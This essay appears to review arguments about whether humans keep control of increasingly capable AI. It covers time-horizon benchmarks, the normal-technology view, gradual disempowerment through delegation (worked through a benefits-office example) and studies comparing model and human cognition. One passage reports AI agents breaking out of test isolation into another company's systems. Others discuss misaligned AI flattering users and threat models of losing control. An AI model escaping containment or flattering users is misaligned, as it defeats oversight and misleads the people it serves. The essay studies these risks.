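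The research group METR tests models on tasks closer to ordinary work, mostly in software. It times skilled people on these tasks, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, called the model's time horizon. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives estimates of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in 2025. A later correction lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. By May 2026, METR estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

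METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks, so the Mythos figure is a lower bound and can't be used to tell whether progress has since sped up or slowed down. A time horizon also doesn't mean that a model can work alone for that long. If a project consists of five tasks of that length, and each needs the one before it to be right, a model with a 50% chance of success at each would finish the project about 3% of the time (0.5⁵), unless someone caught its mistakes along the way.

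Tasks that a program can mark are also the easiest to turn into tests. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026) tested agents on work that is harder to mark. The researchers gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering. The papers' original authors judged the results and rejected both. A repeat of one case with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar result.

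Two papers are a very small sample, the judges had already answered the same questions in their own way, and stronger models have come out since. Even so, the result fits badly with the idea that a system with near-perfect scores on hard problems is a near-perfect researcher. In a mathematics problem, somebody has already made the question precise, whereas much of the work in research is deciding what would count as a good answer.

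### Strange intelligence

An AI system can do research-level mathematics and still produce research that experts reject. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, suggest that this seems puzzling because people picture intelligence as a ladder, where anything that fails an easy test must be on a low rung and anything that passes a hard test must be able to pass the easier ones.

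The two philosophers define intelligence as the ability to use information to achieve goals in an environment. It becomes more general as the range of goals and environments widens. A single score for overall intelligence is arbitrary, because there are a vast number of possible goals and environments and no neutral way to weigh them against each other. The philosophers call human intelligence familiar and AI's intelligence strange. An AI can be far better than people at one thing and far worse at another, and it can make errors in its best subject that hardly any person would make.

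One of their examples involves image recognition. Researchers can make a program mislabel a picture by changing it too slightly for people to notice. In 2019, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found that the programs were responding consistently to real features of the images that people can't see. Critics had taken the errors as proof that such programs don't recognise objects at all. Humans misperceive images too, as optical illusions show, and nobody cites that as evidence that humans lack intelligence.

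When a person does well on an IQ test, it may be a sign of other abilities, because abilities tend to go together in people. They may not go together in a machine, so we can't infer that a system has broad ability from a brilliant score, or rule out great ability because of an elementary blunder.

The second-species argument needs machines that are "much more intelligent" than humans, which suggests that intelligence can be ranked on a single scale. If it can't, supporters of the argument have to say which abilities would bring control and show that machines are acquiring them. Sceptics also face a problem, because a system could acquire those abilities while it still fails at things a child finds easy. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite the philosopher Susan Schneider, who cautions that people may be caught off guard if they expect AI to become just like us before it becomes superhuman.

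A model's fluent explanation is poor evidence that it reasoned its way to the answer, or that the answer is true, so somebody still has to check. The shallow-imitation argument is right about that, but it is now a much less convincing forecast of what AI can't do.

Imitating human thinking is a weak reason to expect humans to stay in charge, because people who mistake a convincing style for a mind may trust the system with decisions it makes badly. Floridi and colleagues call the appearance of explanation a possible trap for this reason. On their view, human control would depend on people remembering that the machine doesn't understand what it says.

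### Capability without power

The other argument doesn't depend on machines being shallow. Two computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, make it in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool, that its effects will spread over decades, and that people can and should remain in control of it. A normal technology can still be important, and they count electricity and the internet as examples.

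They divide progress into stages that move at different speeds. Laboratories invent a method, such as the language model. Companies turn it into products, people decide whether to use them, and organisations slowly rearrange themselves around the ones that work. Benchmarks measure the first stage. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% of people taking the American bar exam, but this was weak evidence that it could practise law, because the exam tests knowledge more than the judgement that goes into a legal filing. The rejected NeurIPS projects are a newer example of the same gap.

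High stakes slow adoption further. The health-records company Epic developed a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and it seemed accurate in the company's own checks. In hospitals, it missed two thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. One of the signs it used was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, the treatment for sepsis, so it was predicting something doctors already suspected. After failures like this, hospitals and regulators have good reason to insist on long trials.

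More intelligence wouldn't remove all of these limits. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned to beat everyone at chess within hours by playing against itself, because a lost game harms nobody. Self-driving cars improved through similar practice, but it took more than two decades because a mistake on the road can kill somebody. Much of an organisation's knowledge is also in its employees' habits and isn't written down. And somebody has to try a drug or an economic policy on people to find out whether it works, and those people may refuse. Unlike the biologist's wait for cells to grow, many of these delays are imposed by society on purpose.

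Workplaces can take decades to reorganize around a new technology. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity did little for productivity. The gains came when factory owners redesigned their buildings around the production line and changed how they hired and trained workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to follow a similar path. They cite figures from August 2024, now two years old, showing that 40% of American adults used generative AI but that it took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

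*AI as Normal Technology* argues that humans are powerful because of their tools, not their raw intelligence. This fits the cultural account of human dominance. If this is right, better AI would make the people who use it more powerful. They could limit an AI system's tools and permissions, as they already do with other software and with staff. They could audit the system, give it access only to what its task requires, and install circuit breakers that stop it when something looks wrong. Much of human work would eventually consist of controlling AI.

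This argument is meant to hold however fast the methods improve, so high benchmark scores don't weaken it. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* makes a related point when it expresses puzzlement at readers who came to accept its view because GPT-5 disappointed them. By the same reasoning, one strong product shouldn't lead readers to reject that view.

Other evidence does weaken Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. They hold that risks arise mainly when people deploy AI, not while a laboratory is developing it. Yet in July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a test, as METR described in a report the following month. Nobody had deployed the agents, so no hospital or regulator had a chance to slow them down. The company that ran the test was supposed to have isolated the agents, but they got out, and least privilege and circuit breakers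 likewise protect people only if they work when needed.

*Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that when machines replaced human muscle, people moved to work that used their brains. If machines replace brains too, it is unclear where people would go next. Narayanan and Kapoor reply, in effect, that automation makes a task cheap, so people turn to whatever machines can't yet do, including supervising the machines. This works as long as people can judge the work they supervise, which gets harder as the work improves. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a world with AI well beyond today's, and say they don't know what comes after it.

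Narayanan and Kapoor argue successfully that power does not follow automatically from intelligence. But they call their view a prescription as well as a prediction, and people can ignore a prescription. On their account, humans stay in charge if they keep making the decisions themselves.

The essay's own evidence suggests that they don't always do so. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier helped compile a list of about 50 uses of software that predicts how individuals will behave, including whether someone will commit a crime or mistreat a child. They cite the list to show how slowly advanced AI spreads, because most of these systems use decades-old statistical methods. But institutions still use these systems to make serious decisions about people.

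## The case that human control erodes through delegation

Humans could lose control without any machine trying to take it, if institutions hand more and more decisions to AI and gradually stop depending on people. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues made the best-known version of this argument in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, which they released in January 2025 and later presented at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference.

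Kulveit and colleagues think elections, courts and consumer choice have always kept institutions on people's side partly because companies, governments and cultures can't function without human labour, thought and consent. An employer who treats workers badly enough will lose them, but if AI can do the work, the employer no longer needs them. People could still vote and choose what to buy, but they would have much less leverage.

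Unlike the second-species argument, the delegation argument doesn't require machines with large-scale goals that conflict with human ones. Human control could erode even if every AI system did exactly what its operator asked, and the operators were all trying to cut costs or clear a backlog. Kulveit and colleagues therefore doubt that it would be enough to prevent misalignment, which means AI pursuing ends its developers or users did not intend.

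### The economy, culture and the state

Companies need people as workers and as customers. People spend their wages, which makes it profitable to produce the food, housing and films they want. If AI did most of the work, people would earn less in wages. AI-run businesses might also trade more with each other, buying chips, electricity and land, and companies would then earn more by serving those buyers.

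Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people's share of influence shrinks although they may live well, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can no longer get what they need. Suppose people control the spending of 90 units in an economy that produces 100. If the economy grows to 1,000 units and people control 200, their share has fallen from 90% to 20%, but they have more than twice as much to spend. Their loss would become absolute if AI-run businesses bid up the price of land and energy until people could no longer buy enough food with their 200 units. Until then, people's comfort would depend on whoever controlled the other 800 units leaving them alone.

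*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critical response to the paper, points out a gap in the economic argument. If AI systems don't earn wages, all the income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If AI systems do earn money, governments can tax it. Either way, humans as a group might lose nothing, although most could lose a great deal to the few who own the companies. The economic argument therefore supports a forecast of extreme inequality better than one of human disempowerment. But ownership gives people power only if they direct what they own. An investor whose AI adviser picks the shares, casts the votes and summarises the results has wealth but little say in how it is used. People who live on investments also depend on the state to protect their property, and have no wage to fall back on if it doesn't.

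Cultural ideas have always depended on people to invent them, repeat them and live by them. This loosely limited how harmful a culture could become, because a movement that persuaded its followers to starve would die out. AI can now write songs and news and keep lonely people company, so ideas could spread widely without benefiting people. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* acknowledges that this limit would weaken, but predicts that people will remain the audience and will copy those who visibly flourish. However, culture also shapes what an audience wants, so if AI produced most of it, people's choices would limit it less than they appear to.

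Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. In August 1991 Soviet special forces declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the attempted coup collapsed within days. A government that got its revenue from taxes on a few AI companies and policed the streets with machines would have less to fear from a strike or a mutiny.

*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares such a government to a rentier state, which lives on oil money instead of taxing its citizens' work. It names Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, and claims that most people there live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, and the true picture illustrates the danger better, because Saudi citizens are mostly comfortable but can't vote their rulers out. Norway also earns a lot from oil but has remained a democracy, probably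 because it already had elections, independent courts and a working tax system when it found the oil. A government that no longer needs its citizens' work may therefore keep serving them if they have already secured strong controls over it. The paper similarly proposes that governments tax the use of AI before they lose the incentive to look after people.

Losses in one of these areas can speed up losses in another. People with lower wages have less money for unions, political parties and newspapers. A government that relies on AI companies for its revenue will hesitate to restrain them, and if those companies also produce much of the news and entertainment, voters may come to see the arrangement as normal. But the same connections can work in people's favour. Voters who still control the state could tax AI companies and give everybody an income, so that businesses would still need people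 as customers. Kulveit and colleagues describe how losses would reinforce each other, but they don't show that this would happen faster than people could correct it.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) compares the argument about gradual disempowerment with three kinds of disempowerment described by the philosopher Adam Bales. In domination, AI systems actively exercise power over people. In incapacitation, they undermine people's power to get what is good for them. In disenfranchisement, they play the main part in deciding humanity's future. Gradual disempowerment could lead to disenfranchisement without any domination, so people who watch only for domination could miss it.

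### A benefits office, step by step

Imagine an office that decides 2,000 benefit claims a week. Its 40 caseworkers each work 35 hours, which gives them 42 minutes per claim.

The office begins by using a language model to draft its decision letters. Caseworkers still read each file, make the decision and correct the draft. Any of them can choose to write the letter themselves instead, and the manager can cancel the subscription the same afternoon.

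A year later, the model also reads the files and recommends whether to pay. It is usually right, so the caseworkers accept its recommendations more quickly, and the office stops replacing people who leave. Once only 12 caseworkers are left, each has 12.6 minutes per claim. A caseworker can still overrule the model when a claim looks wrong. The manager alone can no longer restore the old system, because that would take 28 more people, but the ministry could rehire former staff within a few months.

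The ministry is pleased with the savings and keeps only two officers to sign off the model's decisions. The law still requires a human decision, and each officer has the authority to reject any of the model's decisions. But they have 2.1 minutes per claim, and reading a file properly takes 20, so together they could check at most 210 of the week's 2,000 claims. They can reverse individual decisions, but they can't undo the move to the model, and the manager no longer has anyone who could run the office by hand. Ministers could still bring back human caseworkers, or be forced to by the legislature or the courts, if they found the money and waited perhaps two years for recruitment and training.

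Nobody seized control. Each change saved money, and claimants may have received faster and more accurate decisions. Authority passed from the caseworkers to the ministers and, in part, to the company that supplies the model, so humans still hold it. For humans in general to lose control, the advisers who brief the ministers, the auditors who inspect the office and the judges who hear appeals would all have to depend on AI as the two officers do. Kulveit and colleagues think competition pushes institutions toward such dependence, though one office isn't enough evidence to show that they are right.

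Delegation can be slow to reverse even when humans hold all the power. From 2016 the Australian government's Robodebt scheme used simple software to calculate welfare debts automatically, with little human checking, and billed hundreds of thousands of people, many of whom owed nothing. The government did not concede in court that one of these debts was unlawful until late 2019.

*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes how such a change could become permanent. Institutions come to see human judgement as slow and expensive, so they remove it. They then lose some of the expertise they would need to challenge the AI, which makes removing more human judgement look more sensible. In Sahoo's simulation, human capacity falls past the point of recovery in 15 to 20 years, or in 25 to 35 if people have formal ways to contest decisions.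 These numbers come from the model's assumptions, not from observations of real institutions, so they aren't a forecast. Sahoo's suggested remedy, which doesn't depend on them, is to reserve some important decisions for slow human deliberation, even where AI is more efficient, so that people stay in practice.

Another proposed remedy is to build AI that helps people to correct it, which researchers call corrigible. A commenter in *the risk of gradual disempowerment from ai*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, argues that corrigibility would solve this problem. The model in the benefits office would already accept any correction, but the officers have no time to make one. It would be more useful if it also picked out the 210 claims that most needed a human reader and warned the ministry that nobody was reading the rest, though someone at the ministry would still have to care enough to act.

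### What imitation contributes

The benefits office can put a language model in a caseworker's place with hardly any redesign, unlike the factories that switched to electricity. The model reads the forms that caseworkers read, follows the guidance written for them and produces the same kind of letter.

For this to happen, the model's output only has to resemble a caseworker's; the model needn't weigh evidence as a caseworker would. *AI as Normal Technology* predicts that the need to reorganise work will slow adoption. A model that fits into existing jobs avoids some of that reorganisation, although regulation and legal liability can still cause delays. The change is also hard to notice from outside, because claimants still receive a similar letter with a person's name at the bottom.

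AI that imitates human thinking makes delegation easier to begin and, for a while, easier to undo. A person can take back a job as long as it is still done the way a person would do it. That gets harder once an office rebuilds its procedures around the machine, for instance by replacing a written file with thousands of automated checks that no person could follow.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) predicts that people will compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AI working alone. If those teams win because they are faster, but their work reflects the person's values less than unaided work would, the economy could drift away from what people want even while people still hold every job. Experiments can measure how readily people defer to an assistant.

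### Whether people would let it happen

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that the convincing accounts of humans gradually losing control either depend on misaligned AI or end with a few humans in charge of everyone else. A few dozen people control the leading states and AI companies. If their AI systems were truthful, these people would learn that they were about to lose power and would have strong reason to prevent it. The response guesses that all humans losing power to well-aligned AI is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. It also expects people to deal with gradual problems as they appear.

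But the response also presents the best case for the other side, which turns out to be more convincing than expected. In this scenario, about 20 AI companies compete in several rival blocs. Many customers prefer AI that flatters them and plays down distant risks, so companies sell it to them. Cautious people deploy less AI and lose ground to the rest. No group of a few dozen people could then stop the process. The scenario depends on AI being somewhat misaligned, but doesn't require it to seek power. The disagreement is therefore largely about how few people would have to cooperate and how honest their AI would be.

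High office might not protect those people either. British officials still collect taxes in the King's name, but he has almost no say in how the government spends the money. A president who signed whatever an AI system prepared could end up in a similar position. Delegation was only part of how British kings lost their power, however. Parliament also fought a civil war against Charles I and had him executed in 1649, and James II lost his throne in the revolution of 1688.

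In *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026), Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences' Institute of Philosophy, objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment leave out this kind of conflict. Jedlička notes that their feedback loops always make things worse, as if people would watch their own decline without reacting. In 1811 and 1812, the English textile workers known as Luddites smashed power looms. In 2023, the Writers Guild of America went on strike, partly to get limits on the use of AI. Many of the workers whom AI now threatens are highly skilled, which may help them to organise. The European Union protects workers more strongly than the United States does, and the Chinese Communist Party tightly controls how companies deploy AI. Jedlička therefore doubts that disempowerment would be global and permanent, as Kulveit and colleagues fear.

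He expects history to branch, reverse or jump instead. He uses "social singularity" to mean a sudden break in society that people bring about because they expect superhuman AI, possibly before anyone has built it. The break might stop the technology, or it might fail and leave the existing order stronger than before. Either way, conflict would decide the outcome, rather than gradual decline.

His examples show that people resist, but not that resistance works. The Luddites lost after the British government sent in troops and made machine-breaking punishable by death. The screenwriters did better because the studios needed scripts. The best reply for Kulveit and colleagues is that strikes and mutinies work when the people in charge depend on the people who refuse, and AI that replaces workers and police removes that dependence. A revolt could succeed while people were still needed and fail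 ten years later. People are tempted to wait when change is gradual, because no single step seems worth a revolt.

Jedlička can answer that people respond to what they expect as well as to what has already happened, so they may act in time, though neither side can say how likely that is. He also accepts that the gradual path might continue for a long time before unrest interrupts it. His critique gives good reason to doubt a smooth, worldwide decline, but less reason to think that people would win the fight.

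### Accumulating damage

A gradual process could also end in a sudden disaster. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts the usual "decisive" picture, in which a superintelligent machine causes one overwhelming catastrophe, with an "accumulative" one. In the second, smaller harms from AI build up and interact until society is so fragile that a modest shock causes an irreversible collapse.

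Her scenario combines manipulation, insecurity, surveillance, economic disruption and the loss of rights. For example, fake videos could make people distrust the news, repeated cyberattacks could weaken hospitals and banks, and layoffs could leave many families without savings. A large power cut that a healthy society would get through could then cause panic, because nobody believes the official announcements and the emergency services are already failing.

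Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions might work extremely well but stop serving people, whereas in Kasirzadeh's scenario institutions break down. Her scenario also doesn't require AI good enough to replace human labour, since a crude system can spread lies or leak data. Backup systems and trusted emergency services would help to prevent the collapse she describes, but would do little for citizens whose government no longer needed them.

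Jedlička criticises Kasirzadeh too for leaving out people's resistance, but Kasirzadeh's account already includes a sharp break at the end. The main difficulty with her account is that she leaves open how much accumulated harm would be too much. Without some estimate, it is hard to distinguish a society approaching collapse from one going through a bad decade.

### Adoption and lost control

The number of organisations that use AI is a poor measure of how much control people have lost. It counts a bakery that uses a chatbot to write its adverts the same as an office where two people sign off 2,000 decisions a week. The benefits office would have counted as a user from the day it began drafting letters with AI, but it lost most of its control later, when it cut its staff. A survey of AI use alone would have shown no change at that point.

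Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, make the general point that delegation alone doesn't establish disempowerment, because people may keep the right to decide, the option of replacing the system and institutions that can revise the arrangement. They describe the problem as a gap between what AI can do and what people can control:

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t),

where t is time, C_AI stands for the capabilities of AI systems that have serious consequences, and C_control for people's capacity to understand, limit and interrupt those systems. Nobody has a common unit for the two, so the formula can't produce a number. As Sienicki and Sienicki note, a growing gap doesn't prove that control has become inadequate, and a constant one may already be dangerous.

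An auditor could measure human control more directly by asking how long an organisation could keep working without its AI system, who could switch the system off without anyone else's permission, and how often staff overrule it. If staff never overrule the system, it may be excellent, or they may not be reading the cases. To find out which, the auditor could insert some deliberately wrong decisions and count how many the staff stop.

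## Whether AI behaves and reasons as people do

A language model can replace a caseworker if it writes the letters that the caseworker would write. Psychologists have started to test how far models resemble people in more than their output. They give people and models the same tasks, then compare their choices, mistakes and effort. Matching mistakes and effort are better evidence than matching choices that a model works through a problem as a person does.

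### A model trained on ten million choices

The most ambitious imitation of human behaviour so far is Centaur, which Marcel Binz and colleagues presented in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, published in *Nature* in July 2025. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1, an open language model from Meta with 70 billion parameters, on transcripts of 160 psychological experiments in which about 60,000 people made more than ten million choices. Each transcript gives the instructions and then everything one participant saw and did, and Centaur predicts the participant's next choice.

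Centaur gives each option a probability. Binz and colleagues scored it with the formula used to train language models, a penalty of −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the option the participant chose. If a participant picks the left-hand of two slot machines and the model had given that choice an 80% chance, the penalty is 0.22. A model that guesses at random gives it a 50% chance, so its penalty is 0.69. On participants whose data was not used to train Centaur, its average penalty was lower than that of almost every model that psychologists had built for a single kind of task.

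In one of these tasks, a player chooses between two spaceships. Each ship usually flies to its own planet but sometimes to the other, and an alien on either planet may give the player treasure. If the first ship strays to the second ship's planet and the player finds treasure there, a player who just repeats whatever worked will take the first ship again, whereas one who considers which ship usually flies to that planet will switch to the second. Most people do some of both. Centaur still predicted people's choices well when Binz and colleagues replaced the spaceships with flying carpets, so it hadn't only memorised the wording.

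Wei Liu and Nai Ding doubted that Centaur understood the tasks at all. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025), they removed the instructions from the transcripts, and in the barest version they left only the record of earlier choices. In another version, they replaced the instructions with one to always answer J. A system that followed this instruction would have predicted J every time. Centaur still predicted the participants' actual choices, often better than the specialised models did. It must have relied on patterns in the choices themselves, such as a participant's habit of repeating or alternating answers.

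Removing the instructions is a fairer test than replacing them. In the version with the letter J, the transcript shows a participant ignoring an order, and a sensible human reader would also expect that participant to keep ignoring it. Centaur predicted best with the true instructions, so it made some use of them, but much of its success evidently doesn't depend on knowing what the participant was trying to do.

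### Prediction without explanation

Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) argue in *Not Even Wrong* that even perfect predictions wouldn't make Centaur a theory of the mind. A theory has to rule something out. No serious theory of memory allows people to remember a long list better than a short one, or memories to become easier to recall over time. Centaur could learn either pattern if it were in the training data. It has about 7,000 adjustable numbers for every human choice it learned from, so it can fit almost any data. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues found that Centaur could recall strings of up to 256 digits, while people usually manage about seven.

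Orr and colleagues also point out that Centaur and the participants did not do quite the same task. In a go/no-go experiment, people press a key when one signal appears and must hold back when another does. The 463 people whose data went into Centaur's training reacted to signals on a screen under time pressure, while Centaur read a description of the session. Nobody has given people that description to see whether they would respond as the original participants did. Centaur also has no equivalent of the effort of holding back, because its speed depends only on the hardware.

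These critics have a stake of their own, since one of them, Christian Lebiere, helped develop ACT-R, a rival approach that builds behaviour out of explicit steps of memory and decision. But they credit Binz and colleagues with a valuable collection of data, and note that the published paper makes a weaker claim than the first draft, which presented Centaur as the first truly unified model of human cognition.

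In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) call the mistake they see here the "ascription fallacy". It consists of using the theory that explains a person's behaviour to explain a machine's because the two behave the same way. They tested language models that had not been fine-tuned on the two-step spaceship task and were given only some information about how it works. These models fitted people's choices about as well as Centaur had, and in some cases the difference was not statistically significant.

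Da Pelo and colleagues take this result as a warning against assuming that Centaur works as the human mind does. The result also suggests that ordinary training on text already makes a model's output resemble people's to a considerable degree, at least on one much-studied task. A company can forecast what customers or voters will choose without knowing why they choose it, so a model like Centaur could give its owner influence over people even if it worked nothing like a human mind.

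### Shared mistakes

Two students who both get full marks may have used completely different methods, but if they fail the same questions, they are more likely to have used similar ones. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) looked for such shared failures in everyday reasoning about cause and effect.

The researchers wrote 433 short problems, each with a blank and two possible completions. In one, a bowl of soup is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and the reader must decide whether the soup gets warmer or colder. In January 2025, 142 people answered 55 problems each. The researchers gave the same problems to 46 language models, 42 of which were open enough for outsiders to inspect.

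People were right only 71% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. They did badly on compass directions. If a painting is north of Ali and he turns round, it is still north of him, but people got only 58% of such problems right when the thing was nearby, and 64% when it was a distant place such as Milwaukee. Details that should make no difference sometimes changed the results greatly. When Ali turned on the stove while coffee was on the table, 79% of people correctly said that the coffee would get colder, but fewer than 1% gave the correct answer when the coffee was replaced with stew.

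The models struggled with much the same problems as people did. The closest match was a small model from Google, Gemma 4 12B. Studdiford and Lupyan sorted the problems into 22 groups by topic and wording, and compared how hard each group was for people and for the model. The correlation was 0.89, where 1 means that the two rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means no relation. Word frequency didn't explain the similarity. Carelessness didn't explain the human errors either, because participants in a second group who were shown the problems they had got wrong tended to give the same wrong answer again, and then defended it.

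Some of these errors may not be failures of reasoning. A reader who sees a stove mentioned in a three-sentence story reasonably assumes it matters, and may picture the stew cooking. Studdiford and Lupyan acknowledge that their problems are somewhat ambiguous, and they asked only for the more likely completion. But if people and models fill in the same unstated details, they still resemble each other, arguably more deeply than if they only got the same puzzle wrong.

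Cognitive scientists often assume that people reason with a *world model*, an internal picture of objects and causes that works the same way whatever the objects are. If so, swapping coffee for stew should change nothing. Studdiford and Lupyan favour a rival view, that the whole situation calls up a familiar pattern and irrelevant details can call up a different one. They couldn't check this directly in people's brains, but they could intervene in the AI models.

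They worked on attention heads, the components through which a language model passes information from one part of a text to another. (Their paper loosely calls these "neurons".) The procedure had three steps:

1. Run the model on a problem, such as the one with the painting north of Ali.
2. Replace one head's activity with its activity on an altered problem. In some alterations the painting becomes a mountain, which leaves the right answer alone. In others "north" becomes "south", which changes it.
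3. Measure how far the model's preference between the two completions moves.

The models had some heads that responded mostly to the swap from painting to mountain, which is a change in content, and others that responded mostly to the swap from north to south, which is a change in the abstract relation. They therefore did represent some of the structure that a world model needs. Studdiford and Lupyan then switched off heads in groups. Switching off the content-sensitive heads quickly made the models less like people, while switching off the heads for abstract relations reduced the models' similarity to people less than switching off heads at random.

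This is good evidence that sensitivity to content helps to make these models human-like, but part of the effect may come from general damage to the models. The content-sensitive heads tend to sit in the early stages of the model, where damage spreads to everything that follows, and switching them off also lowered the models' accuracy more. A badly damaged model will resemble people less for many reasons. The paper's subtitle refers to "shared mechanisms", but the researchers intervened only in the models, so it is an inference that people use the same mechanisms.

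The most accurate models resembled people less. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, got 90% right and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 got 87%, mainly because they avoided traps that people fell into. Gemma 4 12B, the closest match to people, scored 61% on the researchers' measure of its accuracy, which was lower than people scored.

### The cost of thinking

Researchers can compare reasoning models with people on effort as well as answers, because they can measure the length of a model's chain of thought. In *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (*PNAS*, November 2025), Andrea de Varda and colleagues gave DeepSeek-R1 seven kinds of problem, including arithmetic, syllogisms and visual puzzles. They compared the number of tokens it wrote before answering with the time people took.

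Within each kind of problem, the correlation between chain length and people's times averaged 0.57, so chain length accounted for roughly a third of the variation in those times (0.57² = 0.32). Across the seven kinds, the correlation was 0.97, so the kinds of problem that took people longest also produced the longest chains. This second correlation rests on only seven points, each an average.

Three critical letters followed in the same journal, and de Varda and colleagues answered all of them. Hu and Wang (2026) summarise the exchange in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*.

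Marin Dujmović objected that a correlation cannot show whether two systems work alike, and compared the model and the human mind to a car and a bird. De Varda and colleagues replied that they had not claimed a common mechanism, only that both the model and people put in effort in proportion to a problem's difficulty, which is worth explaining anyway. A bicycle courier and a van courier both take longer to reach distant addresses because of the distance, not because their vehicles work alike. On this defence, the finding is real but provides little information about how the model thinks.

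Ivan Vankov and colleagues suspected that the models had simply learned how long each type of answer should look. When they changed the setting for how much effort OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B puts into reasoning, accuracy barely changed on five of six tasks. The model also wrote at length about sums as simple as 2 + 2. De Varda and colleagues answered that the chains of thought were related to accuracy and grew longer with the real complexity of the problems.

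Yueqing Hu argued that a chain of thought might help a model reach its answer without recording how it gets there. The reply was that the length of the chain can reflect a problem's difficulty even if the text isn't a faithful record. People's accounts of how they solved a problem are often unreliable too, but psychologists still learn something from how long they took.

Hu and Tianhong Wang then tested this by running two sizes of GPT-OSS at low, medium and high effort on six of the original tasks. Within tasks, the correlation with people's times was always positive, ranging from 0.24 to 0.91, and it hardly changed with the effort setting. Hu and Wang conclude that the models learned during training how to divide their effort, and that the setting only caps it. But the setting hardly affected how much the models wrote about arithmetic, so the test was weak, and the statistical tests for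 a difference between settings were inconclusive.

Their closer look at arithmetic is more persuasive. They compared easy and hard versions of the sums, such as adding two numbers or three, and adding with or without a carried 1. The models used more tokens on the harder version in 47 of 48 comparisons. People took reliably longer over a carry when they saw the sum in digits, but not when they saw it in words. The larger GPT-OSS model also wrote more when a sum in digits involved a carry, and across the two models carries had no reliable effect when the sums were in words. If a model had merely learned that sums call for a certain amount of text, it would be hard to explain why it writes more at the same step that slows people down.

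Hu and Wang also draw on an experiment by Hu and others with "student" models, which learn by copying the chains of thought of a stronger "teacher" model. The students' chains looked right, but their average correlation with people's times was 0.34, compared with 0.64 for the teachers. The teachers had learned by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, so the resemblance in effort seems to come more from having to solve problems than from imitating human-sounding reasoning.

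### Where the match weakens

Arithmetic and logic problems have a visible structure, and a model might learn to give longer answers to certain forms. In *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, Arthur (2026) therefore used abduction, such as inferring why a lawn is wet, where a problem's form doesn't show how hard it is. In one of the 160 items, Alec works at a renaissance fair, and the story ends with the performers having to pretend that something was part of the act. The reader decides whether Alec jumped up in front of everyone or his phone rang during a performance.

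The time that 120 people took depended heavily on how much they had to read, so Arthur removed the effect of length from both their times and the models' effort. The correlations between the two then ran from 0.23 to 0.55 across seven reasoning models. The best model's effort accounted for 30% of the variation in people's times. Those times were somewhat noisy, so no model could have accounted for all of the variation, and Arthur estimates that the best one accounted for 35% of the part that wasn't noise. People and models also tended to fail on the same items. People were right 82.5% of the time on items that DeepSeek-R1 got right, and 47.8% of the time on items it got wrong.

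One comparison in this experiment weakens the case that reasoning training produces the match. DeepSeek-V3, which had no such training, reached a correlation of 0.20 when Arthur asked it to write out its steps. DeepSeek-R1, which had the training, reached 0.33, but the difference was too small to rule out chance.

The match between AI and people nearly disappeared on a task that depends on a feel for language. Chen, Loca and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudowords as probes*, used invented words that sound Italian. A participant might see *alcolismo* (alcoholism) alongside the invented words *enfi* and *mavinchi*, and pick the invented word that seems closer to it in meaning. Nobody can work out the answer, but Italian speakers agree more often than chance would predict, because parts of words carry hints of meaning.

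DeepSeek-R1's effort did not correlate reliably with people's response times, and OpenAI's o4-mini's effort did so in only one of four comparisons. With 50 items in each experiment, a correlation had to reach about 0.28 to count as reliable, so the experiments could have missed a weak relation. The models' choices didn't match people's well either. When both options were invented words, the five language models agreed with individual participants between 49% and 59% of the time. A much simpler program from 2017, which represents a word by all the short strings of letters in it, agreed with them 66% of the time.

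The models were fluent in Italian but lacked an Italian speaker's intuitions. Chen and colleagues suggest that tokens may be the cause, because the boundary between two tokens may split the part of a word that would give an Italian speaker a hint. They also note that most of these models were trained mainly on English.

### Shortcuts in judgement

People often decide by considering only the most important clue. This shortcut saves time but causes bias when the neglected clues matter. In *Humans and AI Respond Similarly to Task Difficulty* (2026), the sociologist Thomas Davidson examined whether reasoning models allocate their effort as if they used the same shortcut.

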